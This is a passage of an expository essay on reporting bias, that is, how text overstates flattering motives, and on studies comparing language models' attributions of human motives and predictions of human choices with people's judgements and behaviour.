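Even if flattering and hostile accounts were equally common, their errors would not necessarily cancel out. Suppose that for every donor to a children's hospital who writes that she gave for the children, a cynic writes that such donors give to look good. A reader who believed both equally would conclude that donors are half kind and half vain. If most of them gave because a colleague came to their desk to ask and they couldn't think how to refuse, the reader would still have missed the main cause. People who praise or blame someone tend to pick motives that reflect on her character, and giving because a colleague asked reveals little about character.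 People do mention such circumstances when they make excuses, but they rarely need an excuse for giving £20 to a children's hospital.

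## What a language model can learn from biased accounts of motives

A language model trained on fundraising pages learns what donors usually write there, and their actual motives matter only if they change the text.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. They point out that the distorted frequencies are the right ones for some purposes. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of sentences, should be based on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, rather than on how often cats meow. Predicting the next word is a similar task. But someone who asks a chatbot why people give to charity wants to know what actually motivates people, which may differ from the motives they write about.

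### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes that year. Cyc, a large database of general knowledge, once produced the inference that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because a similar gap meant that it contained only famous people from that period.

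Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap to writers leaving out what their readers already know and writing more about what readers find interesting. The philosopher Paul Grice observed the same kind of omission in conversation generally.

Both habits would tend to keep requests out of accounts of giving. A colleague's fundraising page is itself a request for money, so a donor who wrote "Because you asked me" there might be telling the truth but would tell readers nothing new. A donor with no wish to look good could therefore still write about sick children, and written accounts would overrepresent concern as a motive even if nobody were vain or mistaken.

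### Whether models correct for it

Early language models made the problem worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ...", and compared the results with American statistics on how often people do various things. The models' answers reflected some facts that people rarely state, and were more accurate than raw word counts for everyday actions such as blinking and eating. But the models exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. BERT's top completion for "The person is ..." was "killed". Overall, the models' estimates were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were.

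Early results on colour were similar. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because readers already know that bananas are yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' beliefs about colour matched such text more closely than human perception.

Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that books most often pair with the object gave the right answer 44 percent of the time. Given five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82 percent of the time and the largest version of PaLM 81 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how people use words like "most", so that a prompt about "most bananas" brings up the typical colour rather than the newsworthy one.

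The bias persists, at least in small models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Imbalances in how often colours appeared in training text still made biased answers much more likely, though they predicted poorly which answers would be biased. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports a related weakness, which is that models distinguished possible events from impossible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones, perhaps because people write so much about unlikely events.

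Models that learn from captioned pictures have trouble learning what captions usually leave out. Someone who writes "at the game today!" under a photograph doesn't mention that there are 37 people in it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one very large collection describe where things are in relation to each other. Captions also seldom give numbers, say what is absent, or mention what happened before or after. On tests of these skills, open models scored an average of 54 points below people. More data, bigger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap, but captions from people told to include the missing information helped.

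Kamath and colleagues think colours are easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

A large model can probably learn from fundraising manuals and psychology papers that requests increase giving, much as it can learn from encyclopaedias that bananas are yellow. But hardly any text records what share of a particular charity's donors would have kept their money if nobody had asked. Donors not only leave things out but may also sincerely give the wrong reason for their gift, whereas few people asked the colour of a banana would say green.

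### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 1,000 people give to a children's hospital, each from a single motive. Of these, 400 give out of concern for the children, and 600 give because someone asked. Each person then writes down one reason. In the first group, 95 percent write "concern", and in the second, 75 percent do.

| What moved the donor | Number of donors | Wrote "concern" | Wrote "I was asked" |
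|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| The request | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 170 |

The text cites concern 83 percent of the time, about twice its true share of 40 percent.

A short formula describes the relationship:

q = Rp

Here p is the true mix of motives, q is the mix of reasons in the text, and R is the table of reporting habits, meaning the chance that a person with each motive writes each reason. With the numbers above, it gives:

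- share writing "concern": 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.83
- share writing "I was asked": 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.17

Suppose instead that 830 donors acted from concern, 170 gave because someone asked, and everyone wrote the truth. Concern is again the stated motive in 83 percent of the comments. The share would be the same if nobody had acted from concern but 83 percent of donors claimed to. Even learning these frequencies perfectly would not let a model distinguish the three situations, and another million comments would only make the estimate of 83 percent more precise.

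Economists and statisticians face this problem in surveys where some answers are wrong. In *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, Molinari (2008) describes it with equations of the same form and notes that the observed answers do not determine the true distribution.

A reader who knew the reporting habits could work backwards from the text to the motives, but a small error about the habits would make the estimate badly wrong. With the habits above, the share of comments citing concern can only vary between 75 percent, if no donor acted from concern, and 95 percent, if all of them did. Even a large difference in motives therefore changes the text only slightly. Suppose 80 percent of the people who gave because of the request wrote "concern", instead of 75 percent. The same text would then imply that only 20 percent of donors acted from concern. If the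 figure were 70 percent, the text would imply 52 percent.

Some comments are also far more informative than others. Of the 170 people who wrote that they gave because someone asked, 150 (88 percent) were right. Of the 830 who cited concern, only 380 (46 percent) were right. A reader who already knew that 40 percent of all donors acted from concern would learn little from a comment citing it, but a good deal from the rarer admission of having been asked.

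Correcting for the errors requires information from outside the text. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues discuss getting it by checking some of the cases with a method that is never wrong, or by starting from assumptions about how common the errors are. Every method of checking motives is sometimes wrong. Experiments such as the one with the bell-ringers come closest to being error-free, but they measure how much a request raises giving in a group, and seldom record what the same donors later wrote.

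Training does not supply the missing information either. It penalises the model more when the model gave less probability to the words that came next. If the model expects "concern" 83 percent of the time, its average penalty on these comments is 0.66 bits. If it expects "concern" 40 percent of the time, which would be right if everyone wrote their true motive, the penalty rises to 1.22 bits. A model that represented both the true motives and the reporting habits would also predict 83 percent, so it would score no better on these comments than a model that had learned only the 83 percent.

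### Whether training favours the truth

Truth could still have an advantage if false statements were harder to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

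A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent when the errors were random and 49 percent when they all followed one consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solution. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. In another test, where four out of five solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the false solution as more likely in 90 percent of comparisons.

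Self-justification is more like the consistent rule than the random errors. In the invented example, donors who gave because they were asked, but report a different motive, all say they gave out of concern. If motives work like Krestnikov's problems, training would not weaken that pattern, and would reinforce it where it was common.

Krestnikov's results may not apply to commercial language models. The experiments used small models learning mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about larger commercial ones. The models did slightly favor the truth over one consistent false rule, which altered only a single step of each solution, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. But correct arithmetic follows rules that help a model predict the next correct answer, and true accounts of motives may have no such advantage.

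### Learning who is speaking

The invented example understates what a language model can learn, because it lumps all the comments together. Real documents usually contain clues about who wrote them and for whom, and a model that learns to use these clues will predict the text better.

Suppose the same 1,000 donors also write on an anonymous forum, where 95 percent of those who acted from concern still say so, but only 30 percent of the others claim concern. Overall, 56 percent of the donors then cite concern on the forum. A model that can distinguish the forum from the fundraising page will predict the text on both better than one that predicts the same mix of reasons for each. It could also learn that the reasons donors state depend on their audience, which is a first step towards discounting those reasons.

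But the difference between 83 and 56 percent is not enough to determine the true mix. The forum could be the less accurate of the two if its users had other reporting habits, for instance because they admired cynicism. On real sites, the two groups of donors would also be different people.

Some text reveals motives indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for statements that make sense only given some expectation. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "I would have given, but nobody asked me" implies that being asked matters. Readers' reactions also provide clues. If a company announces a donation and the replies joke about its tax bill, a model learns both the respectable reason and how people receive it. Because the record spans so many genres, a model sees many conflicting accounts. It may need these outside clues because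 genuine and false reasons can be worded almost identically, as they were in the choice-blindness transcripts.

Models can also learn to take some sources more seriously than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters:

1. They trained the model on statements that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags.
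2. The training text also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. These always agreed with the statements that had one tag and always conflicted with the statements that had the other.
3. They then trained the model on new statements with both tags, this time without any questions or answers to check them against.
4. Finally, they asked the model about the new names. It was more likely to answer as if a statement were true when the statement carried the reliable tag.

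The effect was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models. Puzzlingly, when the researchers asked directly who a made-up name stood for, the model did better on statements with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag.

In this experiment, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when the subject is someone's occupation, but it works less well for motives. A donor's comment, the charity's thank-you letter and her obituary may all say that she cared about children. A friend who remembers her complaining that she couldn't get out of donating would then look unreliable.

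### Discounting interested sources

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models discount statements from people who have something to gain.

Their first experiment was a counting game in which the same model played both players. The second player made a guess, saw a number from the first player, and could then revise the guess. The number was either advice that the first player had chosen to give or an answer that the second player had secretly seen. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the secretly seen answer than towards the advice, as people do. The models also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. When the models reasoned step by step, they changed their guesses much more than people did, whichever kind of number they saw.

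In the second experiment, models judged recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. There were 16 versions of the speaker, who differed in closeness to the listener and in what they earned for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should respond. The account assumes that a speaker tries to maximise

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

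where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely unselfish one. A friend with nothing to gain is therefore worth listening to, and a stranger on a large commission much less so.

The researchers asked each model how trustworthy the speakers were, how attractive the payments were, and how good the recommended option was. They then checked whether the third answer followed from the first two as the formula predicts. For the four large models without built-in step-by-step reasoning, the average correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91. These models' judgements correlated even more strongly with those of human participants, at 0.92 to 0.94.

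Reasoning models did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7 against the formula, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. It did well when it received the recommendation itself (0.79) but showed no sensible discounting when advising a user who had received one (−0.14).

The third experiment used real advertising, 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. The correlations with the formula fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them only to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even with that sentence, the models generally did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest.

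This shows that the models' opinions of the products hardly followed from their own ratings of the speaker's honesty and payment, but not that the models believed the advertisements. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may also have considered how competent the speaker seemed, which the formula leaves out. Every speaker in this experiment was paid, whereas some in the second experiment had little or nothing to gain, so the models probably had less variation to respond to here. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

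Explanations of one's own motives are harder to discount than advertisements. A sponsored video is usually labeled as such, but a donor commenting on her gift does not mention that her colleagues' approval is at stake. The formula also assumes that speakers choose their words to achieve something, so it can help a reader spot impression management but not a sincere mistake. Finally, a model that discounts a claim in a user's prompt may still have learned from thousands of similar claims during training.

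### Reasons that predict without being causes

A false explanation can still improve a model's predictions. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models predict how each of 750 Americans would answer opinion surveys. The models received each person's demographic details and eight of their earlier answers. From these, GPT-4 predicted 49.6 percent of the other answers correctly. When the researchers added a plausible explanation, written by GPT-4, for each of the eight answers, accuracy rose to between 53.5 and 54.4 percent, depending on the kind of explanation.

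GPT-4 had written these explanations from the description it already had, so they contained no new evidence about the person. They must have helped it use that description better. Having it reason step by step about each new question, without the explanations, did not help.

Joshi and colleagues asked for several kinds of explanation, most of them based on a psychological theory. When one man said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his job, one explanation was paperwork, another was his need for company, and another was his boredom with routine. All the kinds improved the survey predictions by similar amounts, so the improvement is not evidence that any of them gives the real cause. Joshi and colleagues say they cannot check the explanations against people's actual reasoning.

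A plausible explanation does not always improve a model's predictions, though. When GPT-4 predicted people's film ratings, adding explanations that were not based on any theory reduced its accuracy from 34.8 to 24.8 percent. The best theory-based explanations raised it to 39.9 percent.

The researchers also ran a pilot study in which 100 people explained nine of their answers. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to 21 other questions. It was right 39.4 percent of the time without explanations, 46.7 percent with the best model-written ones and 48.5 percent with the participants' own. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The participants' explanations were only about a third as long, so they may have contained more useful information per word, but the study can't show whether they were true.

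A stated reason can predict a person's other answers because both come from the same outlook. If the woman who gave £20 did so only because her colleague was standing at her desk, her comment about children gives the wrong reason for the gift. But someone who writes such a comment probably approves of spending public money on children's hospitals, and will say so in a survey. The comment may also predict her next explanation better than the true cause would, because she will explain her next gift to the same colleagues. Joshi and colleagues tested their method on survey answers and film ratings, so their tests didn't measure whether it could predict what made people act.

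The error becomes visible when circumstances change. Suppose the charity in the invented example stops asking people and just leaves its page online, and all the donors who were moved by concern still give. Someone who took the donors' comments at face value would expect 830 gifts, but only 400 would arrive. If the charity had kept asking, all 1,000 donors might have given again, and the total would not have shown that the comments were wrong.

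## Which motives language models attribute to people

A *motive attribution* is an observer's judgement about why someone else acted. A colleague makes one when he says that a woman gave £20 to a children's hospital because she is kind, and so does a chatbot that gives the same answer. Researchers have mostly compared models with people in two ways. Some ask both to rate a list of possible motives for one act. Others set multiple-choice questions and count how often a model picks the answer that people agreed on.

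### A physician who learns of fraud

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story from an earlier study of people by Brotzeller and colleagues. Dr Bauer, a hospital physician, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. In one version, Bauer tells nobody. In the other three, Bauer reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

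Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had each read the story, with every person seeing only one version. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), they rated 12 statements about what Bauer wanted. There were three statements for each of four kinds of motive:

- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- helping others
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- hostility, such as wanting to humiliate others

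They also rated Bauer's character on 16 traits, such as honesty and loyalty. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models. Each model answered 200 times for each version of the story and each of the two groups, playing a member of the German public whose age, gender and student status varied.

Models and people gave broadly similar ratings of Bauer's character. Most models, like the people, rated Bauer higher for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet, and usually highest for telling the hospital or the authorities. Their ratings of Bauer's motives differed from people's. The table shows the average ratings when Bauer reported the fraud minus the average ratings when Bauer stayed silent. The figures for people come from the smaller group.

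| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

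Every model rated the wish to help others higher for a physician who reported the fraud than for one who stayed silent, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, but people did not. People also suspected more hostility when the physician reported, mainly when the report went to a newspaper. For newspaper reports, people rated hostility at about 3.7, while the models' ratings ranged from 1.3 to 2.6. Averaged over both groups and all versions of the story, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, but self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower.

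Reporting fraud did not raise people's ratings of Bauer's wish to help others, possibly because the statements don't say who the "others" are, and a physician who keeps quiet may be protecting a colleague. People rated the silent physician's wish to help at 3.24, while GPT-4o rated it at 2.27 and gpt-oss-120b at 1.75. If people were thinking of the colleague, these models gave less credit for loyalty as well as more credit for reporting. GPT-4o's lower rating of silence accounts for about 1 point of its 2.6-point difference from people.

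The link between suspected hostility and judgements of character was also significantly weaker in four of the five models than in people. Among people who read the same version and rated the other motives the same, those who rated Bauer one point more hostile rated Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower. People rated hostility and character in the same questionnaire, so the link does not show that they first guessed at a motive and then judged the character.

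Some of the disagreement may come from how the models use the scale. They gave the maximum rating to all three statements about duty in 45 to 71 percent of responses, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time Bauer told the hospital or the authorities. People's averages may be less extreme partly because some people answer carelessly or avoid the ends of a scale. That could explain why people gave slightly lower ratings for duty, but not why reporting made a large difference to the models' ratings of helpfulness and none to people's ratings.

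Wu and Dreher also tested only one story, in English, and their data don't show why the models answered as they did. They mention four possible causes: training text, post-training, how the models interpreted the prompt, and how they used the scale.

### Newer models and free-text answers

Newer models show much the same pattern as these five. In October 2026, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated the wish to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower, and hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of duty were close to people's, except when Bauer went to the newspaper, where they were clearly higher. These models rated each statement in a separate request,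 so the pattern does not depend on a model keeping its ratings consistent within one reply.

A list of statements can also suggest suspicions to people, such as that Bauer wanted to humiliate others. Free-text answers avoid this problem. In another study by Brotzeller and colleagues, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that coworkers have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it, and participants explained why in their own words. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4, an open model with 12 billion parameters, finish the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

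People named a hostile motive, such as revenge, in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers, depending on the version. Gemma named one in 0 to 1 percent. A different model, which was not told who had written each answer, sorted all the answers into the four kinds of motive. It found an average of about 1.5 kinds in people's answers and about 1 in Gemma's, perhaps because Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion. Naming more kinds of motive gave people more chances to mention a hostile one, but the difference is too small to explain why Gemma almost never mentioned one.

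Gemma attributes hostile motives when a story supplies a reason for hostility. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the share of hostile explanations rose to between 55 and 93 percent. Their measurements of the model's internal activity showed no sign that it was suppressing such explanations in the original physician story.

As a check, they replaced the grudge with an irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving his favourite armchair closer to a window. Hostile explanations stayed rare, at 0 to 7 percent, but the new sentence changed other answers considerably. The share of completions that mentioned duty rose from 35 to 72 percent when Stephan reported the problem inside the company, and fell from 35 to 9 percent when he went to the regulator. The finding that Gemma rarely gives hostile explanations is therefore much firmer than any particular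 balance between duty and kindness.

### Where models are harsher than people

Two of the five models attributed more self-interest to the silent physician than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it at about 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b at about 4.7, while people rated it at 3.80 in the smaller group and 3.28 in the larger one. The other three models gave ratings close to people's or lower. The models' ratings also differed on whether a silent physician might be acting from duty. Gemini rated this at 1.01, almost the lowest rating possible, and Llama rated it at 4.88.

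Gemma explained Stephan's silence by self-interest in all 100 completions. People did so in 81 percent of their answers, but 53 percent also mentioned concern for others, compared with 13 percent of Gemma's completions. In these cases, the models gave good motives for reporting and selfish ones for silence more consistently than people did. People more often allowed that someone might do the wrong thing partly out of kindness.

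A model's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. When Gemma rated the silent physician's motives on the six-point scale, it rated all four kinds lower than people did, including self-interest.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports another case in which models were harsher than people. People gave someone who used statistics to conclude that a man is more likely to be a doctor median ratings of 3 to 4 for qualities such as fairness and intelligence, whereas GPT-4o's median was 2 and Claude's was 1. But these ratings concern how good the person or the judgement is, and a model could call a judgement unfair without suspecting a bad motive. No published comparison seems to have found that models are more cynical than people about motives in general.

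### Picking the most likely motive

In *MOTIVEBENCH*, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on 600 multiple-choice questions, three for each of 200 short scenarios. One question describes what a character did and asks for the most likely motive, another gives the motive and asks what the character will do, and the third asks for both. Every question has six options and one accepted answer. The best model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 80.89 percent, and Yong and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced models fall short of people.

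The scoring makes the shortfall look larger than it is, because a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all three questions correctly. GPT-4o correctly answered 94 to 97 percent of the questions that asked only for a motive, depending on where the scenarios came from.

MotiveBench also compares the models with an agreed answer, not with individual people's scores. Before the final corrections, 15 recruited annotators checked the questions, with five answering each one. Their combined choice matched Yong and colleagues' intended answer 93 percent of the time. A person with a 93 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all three right in only about 80 percent of scenarios (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). GPT-4o may therefore have done about as well as an ordinary person.

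Telling the models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell to 76.33 percent. In one scenario, a music producer called John rearranges his schedule to help an unknown young musician record an album. GPT-4o first gave the accepted answer, that John believes in the musician's potential. After reasoning step by step, it answered that John enjoys mentoring. Yong and colleagues treat this as overthinking. But the second answer is almost as plausible as the first, and John might well have both motives.

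They also examined the questions GPT-4o got wrong and had it explain its choices. They describe its mistakes as over-rational, too idealistic and too reliant on general assumptions. In one scenario, a country singer who values her connection with her audience has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas. The accepted answer is that she will write a song about it to deepen that connection. GPT-4o expected her to organise a fundraising concert because she was committed to local causes.

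This sounds like the same charitable lean as in the ratings of Dr Bauer. However, the analysis is qualitative and does not count the mistakes of each kind, and not all the examples fit. In another scenario, a stockbroker notices that younger investors want sustainable investments. The accepted answer is that he will market such investments to connect with these investors, but GPT-4o chose a series of webinars to show off his expertise. GPT-4o's explanations are also weak evidence about how it reached its answers, since they may be post-hoc justifications.

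No results for current models on the same questions seem to be available. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test, and it includes Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Models follow a story told in pictures and text, and choose every motive that applies to a character's latest action. When the options came from a detailed list of 16 basic desires, the human comparison group, three computer-science graduate students, matched the accepted set exactly 63.9 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 30.7 percent of the time.

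Gemini and Grok added motives outside the accepted set nearly three times as often as they missed motives in it. Chung and colleagues did not examine whether the extra motives were flattering or unflattering. A longer list is not necessarily worse, since people often act from several motives at once.

### Other people's opinions as the standard

All these studies judge models by their agreement with human observers, as does *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Researchers have little choice when the characters are invented, because there is no fact about why a fictional character like Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

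Human opinion is the right standard for some purposes. Wu and Dreher told the models to answer as an ordinary member of the German public would, and the models underestimated how suspicious such people are. Anyone who used these models to replace survey participants, or to predict how the public would receive a whistleblower, would expect too warm a reception.

The instruction also makes it harder to tell which motives the models would attribute to a real whistleblower. A model might be right about whistleblowers' motives and still overestimate how charitably the public sees them.

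Human opinion is a much weaker standard for people's actual motives. Even the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments, who had watched someone make 100 choices, were less accurate than that person, and the people who judged Bauer had read only a few sentences. Observers can also be too cynical, as the prospective law students in Heath's survey may have been about their peers. If people misjudge whistleblowers in the same way, the models could be closer to the truth than the people they disagreed with. But real whistleblowers may also have worse motives than either people or models attribute to them.

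Asking whistleblowers would not settle this, because they have an obvious reason to say they acted from duty. Researchers also cannot look inside people to verify such reports, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out about experiments in general. Measures of behavior, where they exist, are a better check.

Human observers also disagree with one another. After adjusting for story version, the larger group rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller group. The larger group had read that the fraud happened some time ago and that they heard about it only later. Its members were also older on average and had been recruited differently, so nobody knows which of these differences mattered. When Wu and Dreher gave the models the matching story and mix of ages, the models' ratings of duty barely changed. A comparison with people therefore depends partly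 on which people the researchers chose, although most of the gaps between models and people were larger than the gap between the two groups.

MotiveBench can show whether a model recognises the explanation that most observers would accept. The observers had an average age of 23.7, and their consensus could favour respectable motives. In the scenario about the music producer, the rejected options include expanding his company and boosting his own reputation. A model that chose either would be marked wrong, even if real producers who behave like John usually have such motives. A model could therefore score highly while making the same mistakes as the observers. Chung and colleagues, whose accepted answers come from another three graduate students, warn against using their test to infer real people's motives in settings such as hiring or policing.

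Half of MotiveBench's scenarios may also present people's stated reasons as their real motives. Yong and colleagues based 50 of them on Amazon reviews, which they describe as reflecting genuine user intent, and 50 on blog posts. A reviewer might write that she bought a phone to keep in touch with her family when she really bought it because her friends had the same one. If the researchers turn her review into a scenario, her stated reason becomes the character's motive, and a model gets credit for naming it.

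The way the reviews were selected may have made them even less representative. Yong and colleagues used language models to pick out texts that expressed psychological needs. For phones, they prioritized reasons such as talking to family or feeling safe while travelling over reasons that concerned only the phone's performance or appearance. A buyer who simply liked the look of a phone would therefore be less likely to appear in the test. The annotators could not correct for any of this, because they judged which option best fitted the scenario and could not find out why the reviewer had bought the phone.

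GPT-4o scored 92 percent on the Amazon scenarios and 77 percent on those built from invented characters. It may have done better on the Amazon scenarios because it had learned the reasons reviewers usually give, or because the questions were easier. The blog scenarios also relied on what writers said about themselves, yet GPT-4o scored only 77 percent on those.

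## How models' expectations of people compare with what people do

If a model predicts that 70 percent of people will share $10 with a stranger, researchers can hand out the money and count how many share it. The result may vary between groups, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Survey answers are a weaker check. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that human research data typically suffer from social desirability bias, so a model could match such data perfectly and still overestimate how well people behave.

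Behaviour is a firmer standard than opinion, but it doesn't settle people's motives, as the woman's gift of £20 showed. In the *dictator game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. Earlier experiments found that people act less generously when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other player. In *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) tested a version meant to arouse more empathy with 200 Japanese adults. It changed neither their generosity nor their tendency to avoid learning the consequences. Some people who share when they know the consequences may therefore be doing so to avoid feeling selfish.

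Giving in these games is still related to generosity. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* pooled data from 22 studies and found that people who described themselves as more helpful gave more in the dictator game.

### Which gamble will people take?

Suppose a woman can have $5 for certain, or toss a coin for $12 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The *expected value* of an option is the average amount it would pay if she could take it many times. To find it, multiply each possible payment by its probability and add up the results:

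0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $0 = $6

Someone who always maximised expected value would toss the coin. Many people would take the $5, which isn't necessarily a mistake because they may prefer certainty.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used expected value as their standard of rational choice. They had five models released by mid-2024 predict which gamble a participant would choose in each of 9,831 pairs from an existing collection. At least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. The table shows the results for two of the models.

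| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | |

When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than people do. Their predictions still correlated slightly better with people's choices, because people do tend to prefer the gamble that pays more on average.

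Asking a model to predict one participant's choice may exaggerate its error, because the model should name the more popular gamble even if it expects only 60 percent of people to take it. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble. The results were similar, though the correlations with expected value were slightly lower. A high correlation means that little besides expected value affected a model's predictions, whereas caution and other considerations clearly affected people's choices. The model may still have expected some people to pick the gamble with the lower expected value.

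The researchers also had GPT-4o predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational, and closer to what the human participants had done.

### The same theory in reverse

Liu and colleagues then tested the opposite skill, working out what someone likes from what she chooses. They used an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017) in which people looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one red sweet when she could have had a blue one and a green one probably likes red a lot. Her choice would be weaker evidence of that if she had turned down only a blue one.

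People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes the chooser is close to rational. GPT-4o's rankings, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings differed more from the mathematical model's. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, but its rankings were still closer to people's than to the mathematical model's.

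GPT-4o's expectations of people thus matched what people expect of each other much more closely than what people do. Readers of its explanations could easily miss the error, because most of them have the same expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these expectations partly from books and articles whose editors had removed mistakes and bad logic, but they did not test this.

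The two halves of the study aren't fully comparable, because nobody asked people to predict the same gambles. Faro and Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be less swayed by risk, in either direction, than they are themselves. People therefore seem to make the same kind of error as GPT-4o, but perhaps a much smaller one. The choices between sweets also involved no probabilities, so the choosers had little opportunity to be irrational.

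### What newer models choose for themselves

Later studies have mostly tested what models choose, which can differ from what they expect of people. A good chess player can predict a beginner's blunders without making them. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models gave much the same answers whether they were predicting a participant's choice or making their own, so the later studies offer some evidence about what models expect of people.

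In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models classic questions from psychology. One pair of questions shows how wording can change people's preferences. In the first, people receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both, yet most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

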